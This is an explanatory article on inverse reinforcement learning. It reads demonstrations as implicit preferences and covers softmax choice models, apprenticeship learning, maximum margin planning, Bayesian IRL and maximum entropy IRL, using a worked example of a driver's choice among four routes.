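# Demonstrations as implicit preferences in inverse reinforcement learning

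## What it means to read a demonstration as a preference

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation in a task according to how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies that function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, someone who already does the task supplies the behaviour, and the algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

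Other authors describe the same task in terms of preferences. Arora and Doshi (2018), in a survey of the field, define IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat it as a statistical problem of finding out what an agent wants. But behaviour reveals a preference only if the person could have acted otherwise. A driver's use of a free road is some evidence of how they value money and time if a toll road runs beside it, but not if there is no other road.

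Researchers usually infer reward functions from demonstrations because reward functions are hard to write down. Highway driving involves following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane and against changing lanes too often. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently assign weights to all of these. Showing a learner how to drive is much easier. Copying the demonstrator's exact movements would not work because the traffic differs on every trip, but a reward function still applies on roads the demonstrator never drove. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adds uses in which nobody wants to replace the demonstrator, such as predicting what other cars will do or guessing a customer's tastes from their browsing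 history.

### States, policies and returns

IRL takes its formal setting from reinforcement learning, where a Markov decision process (MDP) models a task that unfolds in steps. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. In route planning, the states are junctions, the actions are the roads out of each junction, and each stretch of road carries a reward that depends on its length and toll. An IRL problem is an MDP with demonstrations in place of the reward function.

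A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from the start of the task to the end produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. The return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one so that more distant rewards count for less, but discounting is unnecessary for a drive to work.

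An unrestricted reward function can assign any number to any state, so a handful of demonstrations would reveal little about it. Much of the field therefore assumes that reward is linear in features. A feature is something the learner can measure, such as minutes elapsed or collisions. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, the reward is r(s) = w · φ(s), a weighted sum with unknown weights w. A trajectory's return is then the same weighted sum of its feature totals, and the task of IRL is to find w.

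The feature expectations of a policy π, which Abbeel and Ng write as μ(π), are the average feature totals it produces. The policy's expected return is w · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal expected returns whatever the weights w are, even if they drive quite differently.

Consider a driver with four routes to work. Route A takes 20 minutes and costs 4 in tolls. Route B takes 30 minutes and is free. Route C takes 25 minutes and costs 4, and route D takes 40 minutes and is free. The return of a route is

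R = −w_t × minutes − w_c × toll

where w_t is the cost to the driver of one minute and w_c the cost of one unit of toll. A driver who alternates between A and B has feature expectations of 25 minutes and a toll of 2. The learner knows the map and the prices. It does not know w_t or w_c, and one morning it observes the driver taking B.

### The demonstration must win

The simplest reading of that trip is that B was the best route available. In general, if τ_D is the demonstration and Ξ (the choice set) contains every trajectory that the demonstrator could have produced,

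R(τ_D) ≥ R(τ) for every τ in Ξ.

This inequality is the strictest form of IRL's central assumption. It treats a single demonstration as many preferences, one for the demonstrated behaviour over each alternative. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the demonstrator controls only the actions, so the inequality instead requires the demonstrator's policy to have an expected return at least as high as that of every other policy.

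For the driver, the list has three entries. B beats A only if −30w_t ≥ −20w_t − 4w_c, which simplifies to w_c ≥ 2.5w_t. B beats C only if w_c ≥ 1.25w_t. B beats D only if w_t ≥ 0. The condition from C adds nothing to the other two, so the whole trip comes down to

w_c ≥ 2.5w_t ≥ 0.

The driver gave up ten minutes to save 4 units of toll, so a unit of toll must be worth at least two and a half minutes to them. That still leaves a wide range, since a driver who values a unit at three minutes and one who values it at an hour would both have taken B.

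The strict inequality works poorly when a person's choices vary in ordinary ways. Suppose the driver takes A the next day. Now w_c must also be at most 2.5w_t, so the driver must be exactly indifferent between A and B. A third trip by D forces both weights to zero, which would mean that the driver cares about neither time nor money.

### The demonstration as a probable winner

The standard repair is to assume that better trajectories are more likely, without requiring that the best one always wins. Under softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a demonstration is

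P(τ_D | w) = exp(β R(τ_D)) / Σ exp(β R(τ)), with the sum running over every τ in Ξ.

The exponential gives every option a nonzero probability, and options with higher returns a larger one. The denominator, called the partition function, sums the exponentials over the whole choice set so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow return. The same formula was later derived from the principle of maximum entropy, but using it to describe behaviour requires only the assumption that people usually, but not always, pick what is better for them.

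Take a thrifty driver with w_t = 0.1 and w_c = 0.5, and set β = 1.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Return | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | −4.0 | 0.19 |
| B | 30 | 0 | −3.0 | 0.51 |
| C | 25 | 4 | −4.5 | 0.11 |
| D | 40 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.19 |

B is the best route for this driver, but the driver takes another route about half the time. At β = 0 the choice is random and B's probability is 0.25. That probability rises to 0.76 at β = 2 and 0.99 at β = 5, and as β goes to infinity the softmax rule becomes the strict inequality again. Only the product of β and the weights enters the formula, so doubling both weights has the same effect as doubling β. Demonstrations alone cannot distinguish a driver with strong preferences from one who acts on weak preferences very consistently, and the analyst has to fix either β or the scale of the weights.

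The algorithm learns from the trip by looking for weights that make B probable. It can pick the single most likely weights, or start from a prior belief over weights and update it by Bayes' rule. In both cases, B's probability depends on its return relative to the alternatives, so weights that give B a high return still explain the choice poorly if they give D a higher one.

Now cut the choice set down to two options. The formula becomes

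P(τ_1 preferred to τ_2) = exp(β R(τ_1)) / [exp(β R(τ_1)) + exp(β R(τ_2))].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who wrote a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If A and B are the only options, the thrifty driver picks B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. This is higher than 0.51 only because C and D are no longer options. The odds of B over A are about 2.7 to 1 with or without them.

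Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, state the rule for any number K of options, show that K = 2 gives Bradley–Terry, and apply it both to single answers from a language model and to the summed rewards of two trajectories. They also point out that maximum-entropy IRL assumes the same kind of choice. Demonstrations and pairwise comparisons thus follow the same formula but differ in the set of options in the denominator.

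### What the learner has to assume

Suppose a different driver, with w_t = 0.1 and w_c = 0.2, takes B. A is slightly better for this driver (a return of −2.8 against −3.0), so the strict reading of the trip, w_c ≥ 2.5w_t, is false. At least one of the learner's assumptions is wrong, and the error has three possible sources.

One is the choice set, because the driver may never have heard of route A. B is the best of B, C and D, and a learner who left A out would have correctly drawn the weaker conclusion that w_c ≥ 1.25w_t. For a robot arm or a car, the choice set is every physically possible movement, and no demonstrator has considered them all.

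Reading a demonstration as a preference also depends on the behavioural model, the assumed link between return and choice. Strict optimality and softmax are two such links. Softmax can apply once to whole trajectories, as above, or separately to each action, based on the best return still attainable after taking it. People also choose for reasons that neither version includes. For example, the driver may have taken B to show a passenger the way around the toll booth.

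*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), first presented in 2016, tested this last case. Online participants moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right one, while others had to show its location to a partner who would see their path. The showing group took the path that best distinguished the goal from its neighbours on 1.82 of every three scored trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

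In a second experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or carried a penalty. Participants who were showing the task looped back and forth across safe colours, which no efficient route would do. A standard IRL algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, yet it learned the rewards better from these paths. A wrong behavioural model therefore does not always impair learning, though these participants were changing their behaviour to help the learner.

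The remaining assumption concerns how good the demonstrator is. The driver may know all four routes and follow the softmax rule, but still have taken B by mistake. With these weights, the driver takes B on 30 per cent of mornings at β = 1 and on about 2 per cent at β = 20. The suboptimality gap, which is the return of the best policy minus the return the demonstrator achieves, measures the same thing in units of return. The thrifty driver in the table loses 0.55 on average at β = 1 and 0.26 at β = 2. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats many kinds of human feedback as choices of this sort, proves that the average loss falls steadily as β rises. For a given reward function and choice set, β and the average loss therefore determine each other.

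Abbeel and Ng described their expert as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise reward. Bıyık regards near-optimal demonstrations as rare in robotics, because remote control is awkward, robot arms have many joints, and people have cognitive limits. He also cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. In that case, even a perfect inference from a person's driving would recover the wrong preferences for the car.

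The learner cannot tell from a single trip by B which of the three explanations is right. A driver who has not heard of A, one who is guiding a passenger, and one who made a mistake all produce the same trajectory.

### How much one demonstration says

If the assumptions hold, a demonstration reveals much more about the driver's preferences than a typical comparison does. Every possible combination of the ratio and signs of w_t and w_c can be represented as a direction on a circle. Learning that the driver prefers B to A rules out half the circle, while learning that the driver prefers B to all three alternatives leaves only about 22 degrees, or 6 per cent of it.

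In the softmax version, the extra information comes from the other routes the driver rejected. A learner might begin by giving equal probability to the thrifty driver and to one who dislikes tolls just as much but enjoys being on the road (w_t = −0.1, w_c = 0.5). If it learns only that the driver chose B over A, its probability for the thrifty driver falls from 0.5 to 0.43, because someone who enjoys driving would choose B over A even more reliably. If it sees the driver choose B from all four routes, that probability instead rises to 0.66, because the other driver would probably have taken D.

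The advantage of a demonstration over a single comparison depends on the question. When the alternative is a driver in a hurry (w_t = 0.2, w_c = 0.1), the comparison of B with A raises belief in the thrifty driver to 0.81, and the full demonstration raises it to 0.80. These two drivers differ most on route A, and a well-chosen comparison can focus on that route. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated grid worlds. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward function fastest at the start, when little was known, and comparisons became the better choice later, for fine-tuning. Their simulated demonstrators optimised over the same trajectories that the learner assumed, so the result shows the value of a demonstration when the learner's choice set is right.

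With a real person, the learner's assumption about which options were considered is doubtful. In a comparison, the experimenter shows the person both options and records them. In the driving example, the learner wrote the list of four routes and the driver never saw it, which is why Jeon and colleagues call such an implicit choice set "risky". If the driver did not know that D existed, the learner's probability that the driver is thrifty should be 0.42 after the trip, not 0.66, and the learner could not detect the error from the trip alone.

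## 2000–2007: the demonstration must beat every alternative

Economists inferred preferences from choices long before computer scientists did. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that shoppers who buy one basket of goods when they could afford another reveal a preference for the first. Sydney Afriat turned this idea, known as revealed preference, into a test in 1967. Given a finite record of prices and purchases, he wrote down a set of linear inequalities that has a solution exactly when some utility function could explain the record. He had to rule out flat utility functions, which fit every record because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could have bought any of them.

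In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked a similar question in control engineering, namely which quadratic cost functions make a given control law optimal for a linear system. According to a 2024 McGill University lecture, Boyd and colleagues addressed the general case for such systems in 1994, and Ng and Russell produced the first version for MDPs.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

In the simplest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy and how the environment responds to every action, and rewards depend only on the state. Action labels are arbitrary, so we can call the demonstrator's action a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the table of next-state probabilities after a₁, with one row per state, and let P_a be the corresponding table for another action a. R is the list of rewards and γ is the discount factor.

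The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. For all states at once, V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

with the inequality holding in every row. Each row compares the average value of the next state after a₁ with the average after a. The current state's reward drops out because the demonstrator collects it either way, as Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in deriving the condition. It is enough to check one change of action at a time, since a policy that no such change can improve is already optimal. A task with 25 states and four actions has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies but only 75 of these inequalities.

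Suppose there are two rooms, and the demonstrator always goes to the right-hand room or stays there. The only other action leads to the left-hand room. The matrix condition then reduces to R_right ≥ R_left, which is all we can infer from a complete record of this policy.

The zero reward always satisfies the condition, because every value is then zero. So does any constant reward, since no action can lead to a better state if all states are equally good. These solutions are degenerate: they fit whatever the demonstrator does. (Constants are harmless only because the task never ends. In a task that ends on arrival, a constant negative reward per step favours the shortest route.)

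Even after constant rewards are excluded, many reward functions still fit the demonstration. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change any preference. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown in 1999 that a designer can also add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it on leaving, suitably discounted, without changing which policy is best. More observations of the same optimal policy cannot distinguish between these reward functions.

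Observing the demonstrator under different conditions can sometimes narrow the range of possible rewards. If the toll in the driving example fell from 4 to 2 and the driver switched from B to A, a unit of toll must be worth between two and a half and five minutes to the driver, whereas the original trip set only the lower limit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that when a demonstrator's choices include some randomness, behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to a constant.

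Ng and Russell wanted a single reward for a single environment, so they added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Later work on demonstrators of different skill keeps the whole set instead. Ng and Russell's rule is a linear programme, which has a linear objective and linear constraints and can be solved with standard software. For each state, it measures how much worse the demonstrator would do by taking the next-best action once and then returning to the policy. It maximises the sum of these gaps, minus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The size of each reward is capped because the programme could otherwise widen the gaps without limit by scaling up all the rewards.

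In the two-room task with a cap of 1, the objective is

2(R_right − R_left) − λ(|R_right| + |R_left|).

For any λ below 2, the solution assigns a reward of 1 to the right-hand room and −1 to the left. Above 2, both rewards are zero, which is the degenerate solution again, even though the demonstrator's behaviour hasn't changed. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give a variant that sums the gaps to all the other actions, which is an equally arbitrary way to choose a reward.

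One of Ng and Russell's experiments used a five-by-five grid in which the agent had to reach the upper-right corner, the only square with a reward. Moves went in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. Given an optimal policy and a suitable penalty, the linear programme recovered a reward function close to the true one. The penalty favours functions with few nonzero rewards, and the true function had exactly one. The experiment therefore shows that the selection rule works when the true reward function is of the kind the penalty favours.

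A demonstrator rarely provides a complete policy, so the learner usually has only trajectories. Ng and Russell addressed this case in 2000 by estimating the returns of policies through simulation and looking for reward weights under which the demonstrator earned a higher return than the policies tried so far. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng built a method on that step and proved a guarantee on its performance.

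### Beating every policy found so far

Abbeel and Ng did not need the reward function itself. They wanted a policy that would do about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown weights. Their algorithm first averages the feature totals over the demonstrations to estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. It then starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats these steps:

1. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
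2. Stop if t is no greater than a chosen tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
4. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose the expert is the driver who took B (30 minutes, no toll) and the learner starts with A (20 minutes, a toll of 4). B is slower but free, so the weights that most favour it over A reward time on the road and penalise tolls. The best policy for those weights is D, the 40-minute free route. B must now beat both A and D, and its margin is widest when the weights penalise a unit of toll five times as heavily as a minute. The best route for those weights is B. The learner has matched the expert, so no weights can give a positive margin, and the search stops without comparing B with C.

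The performance guarantee follows from the linear reward. If a policy π has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every w of length at most 1. The true weights are among these, so the learner does not need to know them. Nor does the expert have to be optimal. When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on its list is within ε of the expert's return or better, but the learner cannot tell which one. A designer can inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can draw a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature totals match the expert's.

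Abbeel and Ng proved that the search ends after a number of rounds that grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features. They also showed that

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For 15 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. The bound covers the worst case, and their experiments needed far fewer.

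In a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of them rewarded, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more. One such method repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, so it learned nothing about unvisited squares. The algorithm learned a weight for each region, which applied to all 256 squares in it.

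In the driving experiment, one author demonstrated each style once, driving for two minutes on a simulated highway. The car always moved faster than the traffic and could change lanes or leave the road. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers chose a policy by inspection. The table gives the average value of the collision feature for the demonstrator and the learner, with the weight that produced the chosen policy.

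| Driving style | Demonstrator | Learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

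The last two demonstrators collided equally often, but only one was trying to collide. The learned weights reflect this difference, since the middle-lane driver's weight is close to zero for collisions and 0.81 for the middle lane. In the first style, however, the learner gave the middle and left lanes almost the same weight (0.0078 and 0.0077), even though the driver preferred the middle. Abbeel and Ng offered no guarantee about the weights. They had no true reward function to score against, so they could report only that the learned driving resembled the demonstrations.

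*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on AI alignment, treats the search for a reward as training a classifier to tell the expert apart from the learner's attempts so far. The learner then looks for behaviour that the classifier would label as the expert's. On this account, a set of weights can separate the expert from those attempts in one round without describing what the expert wants. The first weights in the route example did this, even though they implied that the driver enjoyed sitting in traffic.

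### When the learner knows the signs

A learner that matches the expert's features also copies the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's bound is two-sided, so the learner does neither much worse nor much better than the expert. They removed the upper limit by assuming that the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters.

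Suppose a driver chooses route D, which is free and takes 40 minutes, although route B is also free and takes 30. If longer times and higher tolls never make a route better, B is at least as good as D for any driver, and a learner can switch to B without knowing the weights on time and tolls. If the driver chooses B instead, every faster route has a toll, and knowing only the signs of the weights is not enough to justify a switch.

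Syed and Schapire turned this reasoning into a game. They wrote the features so that more of each is better. The learner picks a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and an opponent picks nonnegative weights that sum to one. The learner's payoff is its lead over the expert,

w · μ(π) − w · μ_E.

The learner maximises this lead for the worst weights the opponent could pick. This worst-case lead is never negative. If the opponent chose weights first, the learner could answer with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order of play does not change the result when the learner can mix policies. If some policy is better than the expert's on every feature, the lead is strictly positive.

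Their algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's in a driving simulator, using two demonstrators. The first drove fast and did not care about collisions, and had 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched that rate, while Syed and Schapire's drove at the same speed and had 0.5. The second demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit cars and left the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied all of this, including 2.23 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed with no collisions and stayed on the road.

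Syed and Schapire also ran their algorithm with no demonstrator, and the result was the same as with the bad driver. The car drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. So the improvement on the bad driver came from the feature signs the researchers had supplied, and the demonstration seems to have contributed nothing. A wrong sign would mislead the learner. For a feature whose sign is unknown, Syed and Schapire recommend including both it and its negative. When every feature is paired with its negative, the algorithm's guaranteed lead over the demonstrator falls to zero and it goes back to imitation.

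Learning is still easier when the demonstrator is good. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire (2010) studied a learner that predicts the expert's action in each state. If its error rate is ε, its loss relative to the expert is at most on the order of √ε, and this bound improves to the order of ε when the expert is close to optimal. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

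### A margin that grows with the difference

A mobile robot's planner finds the lowest-cost path across a map, but someone has to decide what grass, trees and roads should cost. Engineers did this by hand, adjusting the costs until the paths looked right. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned the costs from example paths, often from several maps with different starts and goals. They wanted costs that would make the planner's best path look like the person's, and did not claim to recover what the person really wanted.

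The demonstrated path τ_i must have a higher return than every alternative τ by at least L_i(τ), a measure of how much τ differs from τ_i. A simple choice for L_i is the number of places that τ visits but the demonstration does not. A path that strays by one square then needs to be only slightly worse, while a path on the other side of the map must be much worse. A reward of zero everywhere fails this test because it gives every path the same return.

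No weights may satisfy all the requirements, so each demonstration also gets a slack variable ζ_i, an allowance for falling short. With f(τ) as the feature totals of a path, the method minimises

(1/n) Σ ζ_i + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to w · f(τ_i) + ζ_i ≥ w · f(τ) + L_i(τ) for every τ.

The first term penalises the average shortfall over the n demonstrations, and the second penalises large weights. The researchers also allowed the shortfalls to be squared.

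A large map has too many paths to list, but only the one that violates its inequality most determines ζ_i. To find it, the learner adds L_i to the reward, which makes places off the demonstrated path more attractive, and runs the planner as usual. The resulting path has the highest sum of return and required margin. The learner then adjusts the weights to favour the features of the demonstration over those of this path, shrinks the weights slightly because of the second term, and plans again.

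For the driver who took B, suppose the current weights are w_t = 0.1 and w_c = 0.3, and B must beat every other route by at least 1. B's return is −3.0. After adding 1 to the return of each alternative, A scores −2.2, C scores −2.7 and D scores −3.0. A violates the margin most, by 0.8. It is faster than B but costs money, so the update lowers w_t and raises w_c.

Ratliff and colleagues used this method with A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm that requires every step to have a positive cost. In one test, they learned costs from a single example path drawn on a satellite image, then used them to plan on a different part of the map. The planner stayed on roads when the example followed a road, and stayed hidden among trees when the example kept to the trees.

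They also compared the method with two alternatives on data from a helicopter's laser scanner. A classifier trained to predict the next step was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths matched the examples poorly. For the second alternative, a person labelled areas as low, medium or high cost after seeing the costs that maximum margin planning had found. The resulting costs looked sensible but produced worse paths. Appearance is apparently a poor test of a cost map, since the planner depends on how the costs add up over a whole route. A follow-up paper, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006), extended the method to learn new features when the original ones were not enough.

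### One trip and ten trips

With a margin of 1 over every alternative, the driver's single trip by B gives

- against A: 4w_c − 10w_t ≥ 1
- against C: 4w_c − 5w_t ≥ 1
- against D: 10w_t ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy all three are w_t = 0.1 and w_c = 0.5. These are the thrifty driver's weights, and they make a unit of toll worth five minutes. The trip showed only that a unit was worth at least two and a half minutes, and the more specific figure of five comes from the margins. If D were a short detour from B and needed to lose by only 0.5, the smallest weights would be 0.05 and 0.375, and a unit of toll would be worth seven and a half minutes.

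Now suppose the learner watches ten trips, and the driver takes A twice, B six times, C once and D once. As with the earlier trips by B, A and D, only the zero reward satisfies the plain inequalities, and no reward satisfies them with a margin of 1. This is an extreme case of the fragility that later theorems on the optimality assumption describe.

Slack makes the problem solvable again. At w_t = 0.1 and w_c = 0.5, the six trips by B need no slack. The two trips by A need 2 each, and the trips by C and D need 2.5 and 2, for a total of 8.5. At zero weights, each of the ten trips falls short by 1, for a total of 10. No other weights bring the total below 8.5, so if λ is below about 0.58, the method returns the thrifty driver again and treats the other four trips as exceptions.

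If the driver had taken A instead of B on one more morning, the thrifty weights would need a total slack of 10.5. Zero weights would still need 10, and no other weights would need less. The method would return zero weights, meaning that the driver has no preferences, even though the driver took B on five mornings out of ten and no other route more than three times.

The scale of the weights is also arbitrary. Squaring the slack in the original ten trips, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, gives weights of about 0.013 and 0.067 when λ is negligible. A unit of toll is still worth five minutes, but both weights are seven and a half times smaller. A planner that always takes the best route would choose the same routes with either set of weights. But to predict how often the driver will take A, the learner needs to know how strongly a difference in return affects the choice, and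 slack variables do not provide a probability for any route.

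## 2007–2010: the demonstration as a noisy choice among all trajectories

Psychologists and economists were fitting probabilities to choices long before IRL researchers needed to. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started from an axiom about odds. If someone picks one option twice as often as another when only those two are on offer, they should still pick it twice as often after a third option appears. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of such models, gives the formula that follows. Each option j has a positive score v_j, and

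P(j) = v_j / Σ v_k, with the sum running over every available option.

Setting v_j to exp(βR_j) gives the softmax rule. This is why the thrifty driver's odds of B over A were 2.7 to 1 whether or not C and D were available.

The same formula also describes people who never make a mistake, a result economists associate with McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (a 1972 working paper that appeared in print in 1974). Suppose a person always takes the option with the highest utility, but the analyst sees only part of that utility. Option j is worth V_j + ε_j, where ε_j is the hidden part. If the hidden parts are independent draws from the distribution with P(ε < y) = exp(−e^(−y)), the person chooses option j with probability exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k). No other distribution of independent, identical draws produces that formula. On this reading, a driver who normally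 takes B but pays for A one morning may be late. McFadden notes that a driver whose tastes change every day produces the same record as a crowd of drivers with fixed but different tastes, so the draws don't have to belong to one person.

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied this kind of model to a sequence of decisions. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he saw how far an engine had run and either kept it or replaced it. Keeping it changed the options he would face later, so the value of each action had to include the future. The online chapter *Dynamic Discrete Choice* gives the expected value of reaching mileage x, before the month's hidden utilities are drawn, as

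V(x) = 0.577 + log Σ exp(v(x, a)), with the sum running over the two actions.

Here v(x, a) is the immediate payoff of action a plus the discounted value of what follows, and 0.577 is Euler's constant. Rust's algorithm solves this equation for one set of costs, computes the probability of the recorded decisions under those costs, adjusts the costs and repeats. Rust was therefore inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour 13 years before Ng and Russell's paper, and IRL researchers arrived at almost the same equation in 2010.

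### A posterior over reward functions

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), the first probabilistic treatment within IRL, kept Ng and Russell's setting but gave up their search for a single reward function. It gives an example with four states in which the expert keeps returning to s₁. From there, the expert's usual action leads to s₁, s₂ or s₃ with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of these three states would explain the behaviour, so choosing one explanation would hide the fact that the other two also fit.

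They therefore started from a prior probability for each reward function R and updated it on the expert's actions. The likelihood of one observed action is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Z,

where Q\*(s, a, R) is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for ever. Z sums the same exponential over all actions available in s. The parameter α expresses confidence in the expert and does the job of β. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert was not exploring and followed the same policy throughout, so the likelihoods of separate observations multiply. Bayes' rule then gives

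P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × exp(α Σ Q\*(s_i, a_i, R)) / Π Z_i.

The prior encodes what the analyst already knows about the rewards. A uniform prior suits an analyst who knows nothing about them. A Laplacian prior, sharply peaked at zero, suits tasks in which most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior suits planning problems with a few high-reward goals and many low-reward states. For adventure games set in dungeons, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of states differing in a single fact, such as whether a door is locked.

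Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the peak of the posterior under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The programme's penalty λ on the size of the rewards was in effect a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

When a posterior has several peaks, the highest one can be a poor summary of it, so Ramachandran and Amir used the mean. For a fixed policy, the value of each state is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward function. A learner can therefore find the policy with the smallest expected loss by computing the mean reward function and finding the optimal policy for it.

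Computing the mean exactly is impractical, so their PolicyWalk algorithm samples from the posterior. It starts at a random reward function on a grid, finds the best policy for it, and proposes a neighbouring reward function. It always moves if the neighbour is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current one's. Because it uses only this ratio, it doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. Most small changes in reward leave the best policy unchanged, and when the best policy does change, the algorithm adjusts the old one instead of solving the task from scratch.

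Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior and N states, the sampler converges in about N² steps if no reward exceeds a bound proportional to 1/N. They regarded the bound as harmless because multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but this scaling does change how strongly a softmax demonstrator favours good actions. With α fixed and about one observation per state, the proof covers cases in which the evidence is weak, because the demonstrations can shift the odds between two reward functions within the bound by at most a constant factor, however many states there are.

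Ramachandran and Amir (2007) ran experiments on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect expert. One had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked slightly too few steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards much closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value relative to the optimal policy. Scaling the method remained difficult, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian IRL had so far been demonstrated only in fairly simple environments.

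### Matching the averages and assuming nothing else

The ten trips in the route example average 28.5 minutes and 1.2 units of toll. Abbeel and Ng would look for a policy with the same averages, but many different drivers have them. One takes B on 70 per cent of mornings and C on the other 30. Another takes A on 30 per cent, B on 55 and D on 15. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose between them. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated averages, the learner should take the one with the highest entropy,

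H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ).

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The driver's mix of only B and C has an entropy of 0.61, while the highest entropy consistent with the averages is 1.09. Any distribution with entropy below 1.09 favours some routes in a way that the averages do not justify.

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier to each constraint. Write f(τ) for the feature totals of a trajectory and f̃ for their average over the demonstrations. The quantity to maximise is

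−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + μ (Σ P(τ) − 1),

where w holds one multiplier per feature and μ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + μ = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(τ)).

This is softmax choice over whole trajectories, with the multipliers as reward weights and β absorbed into them.

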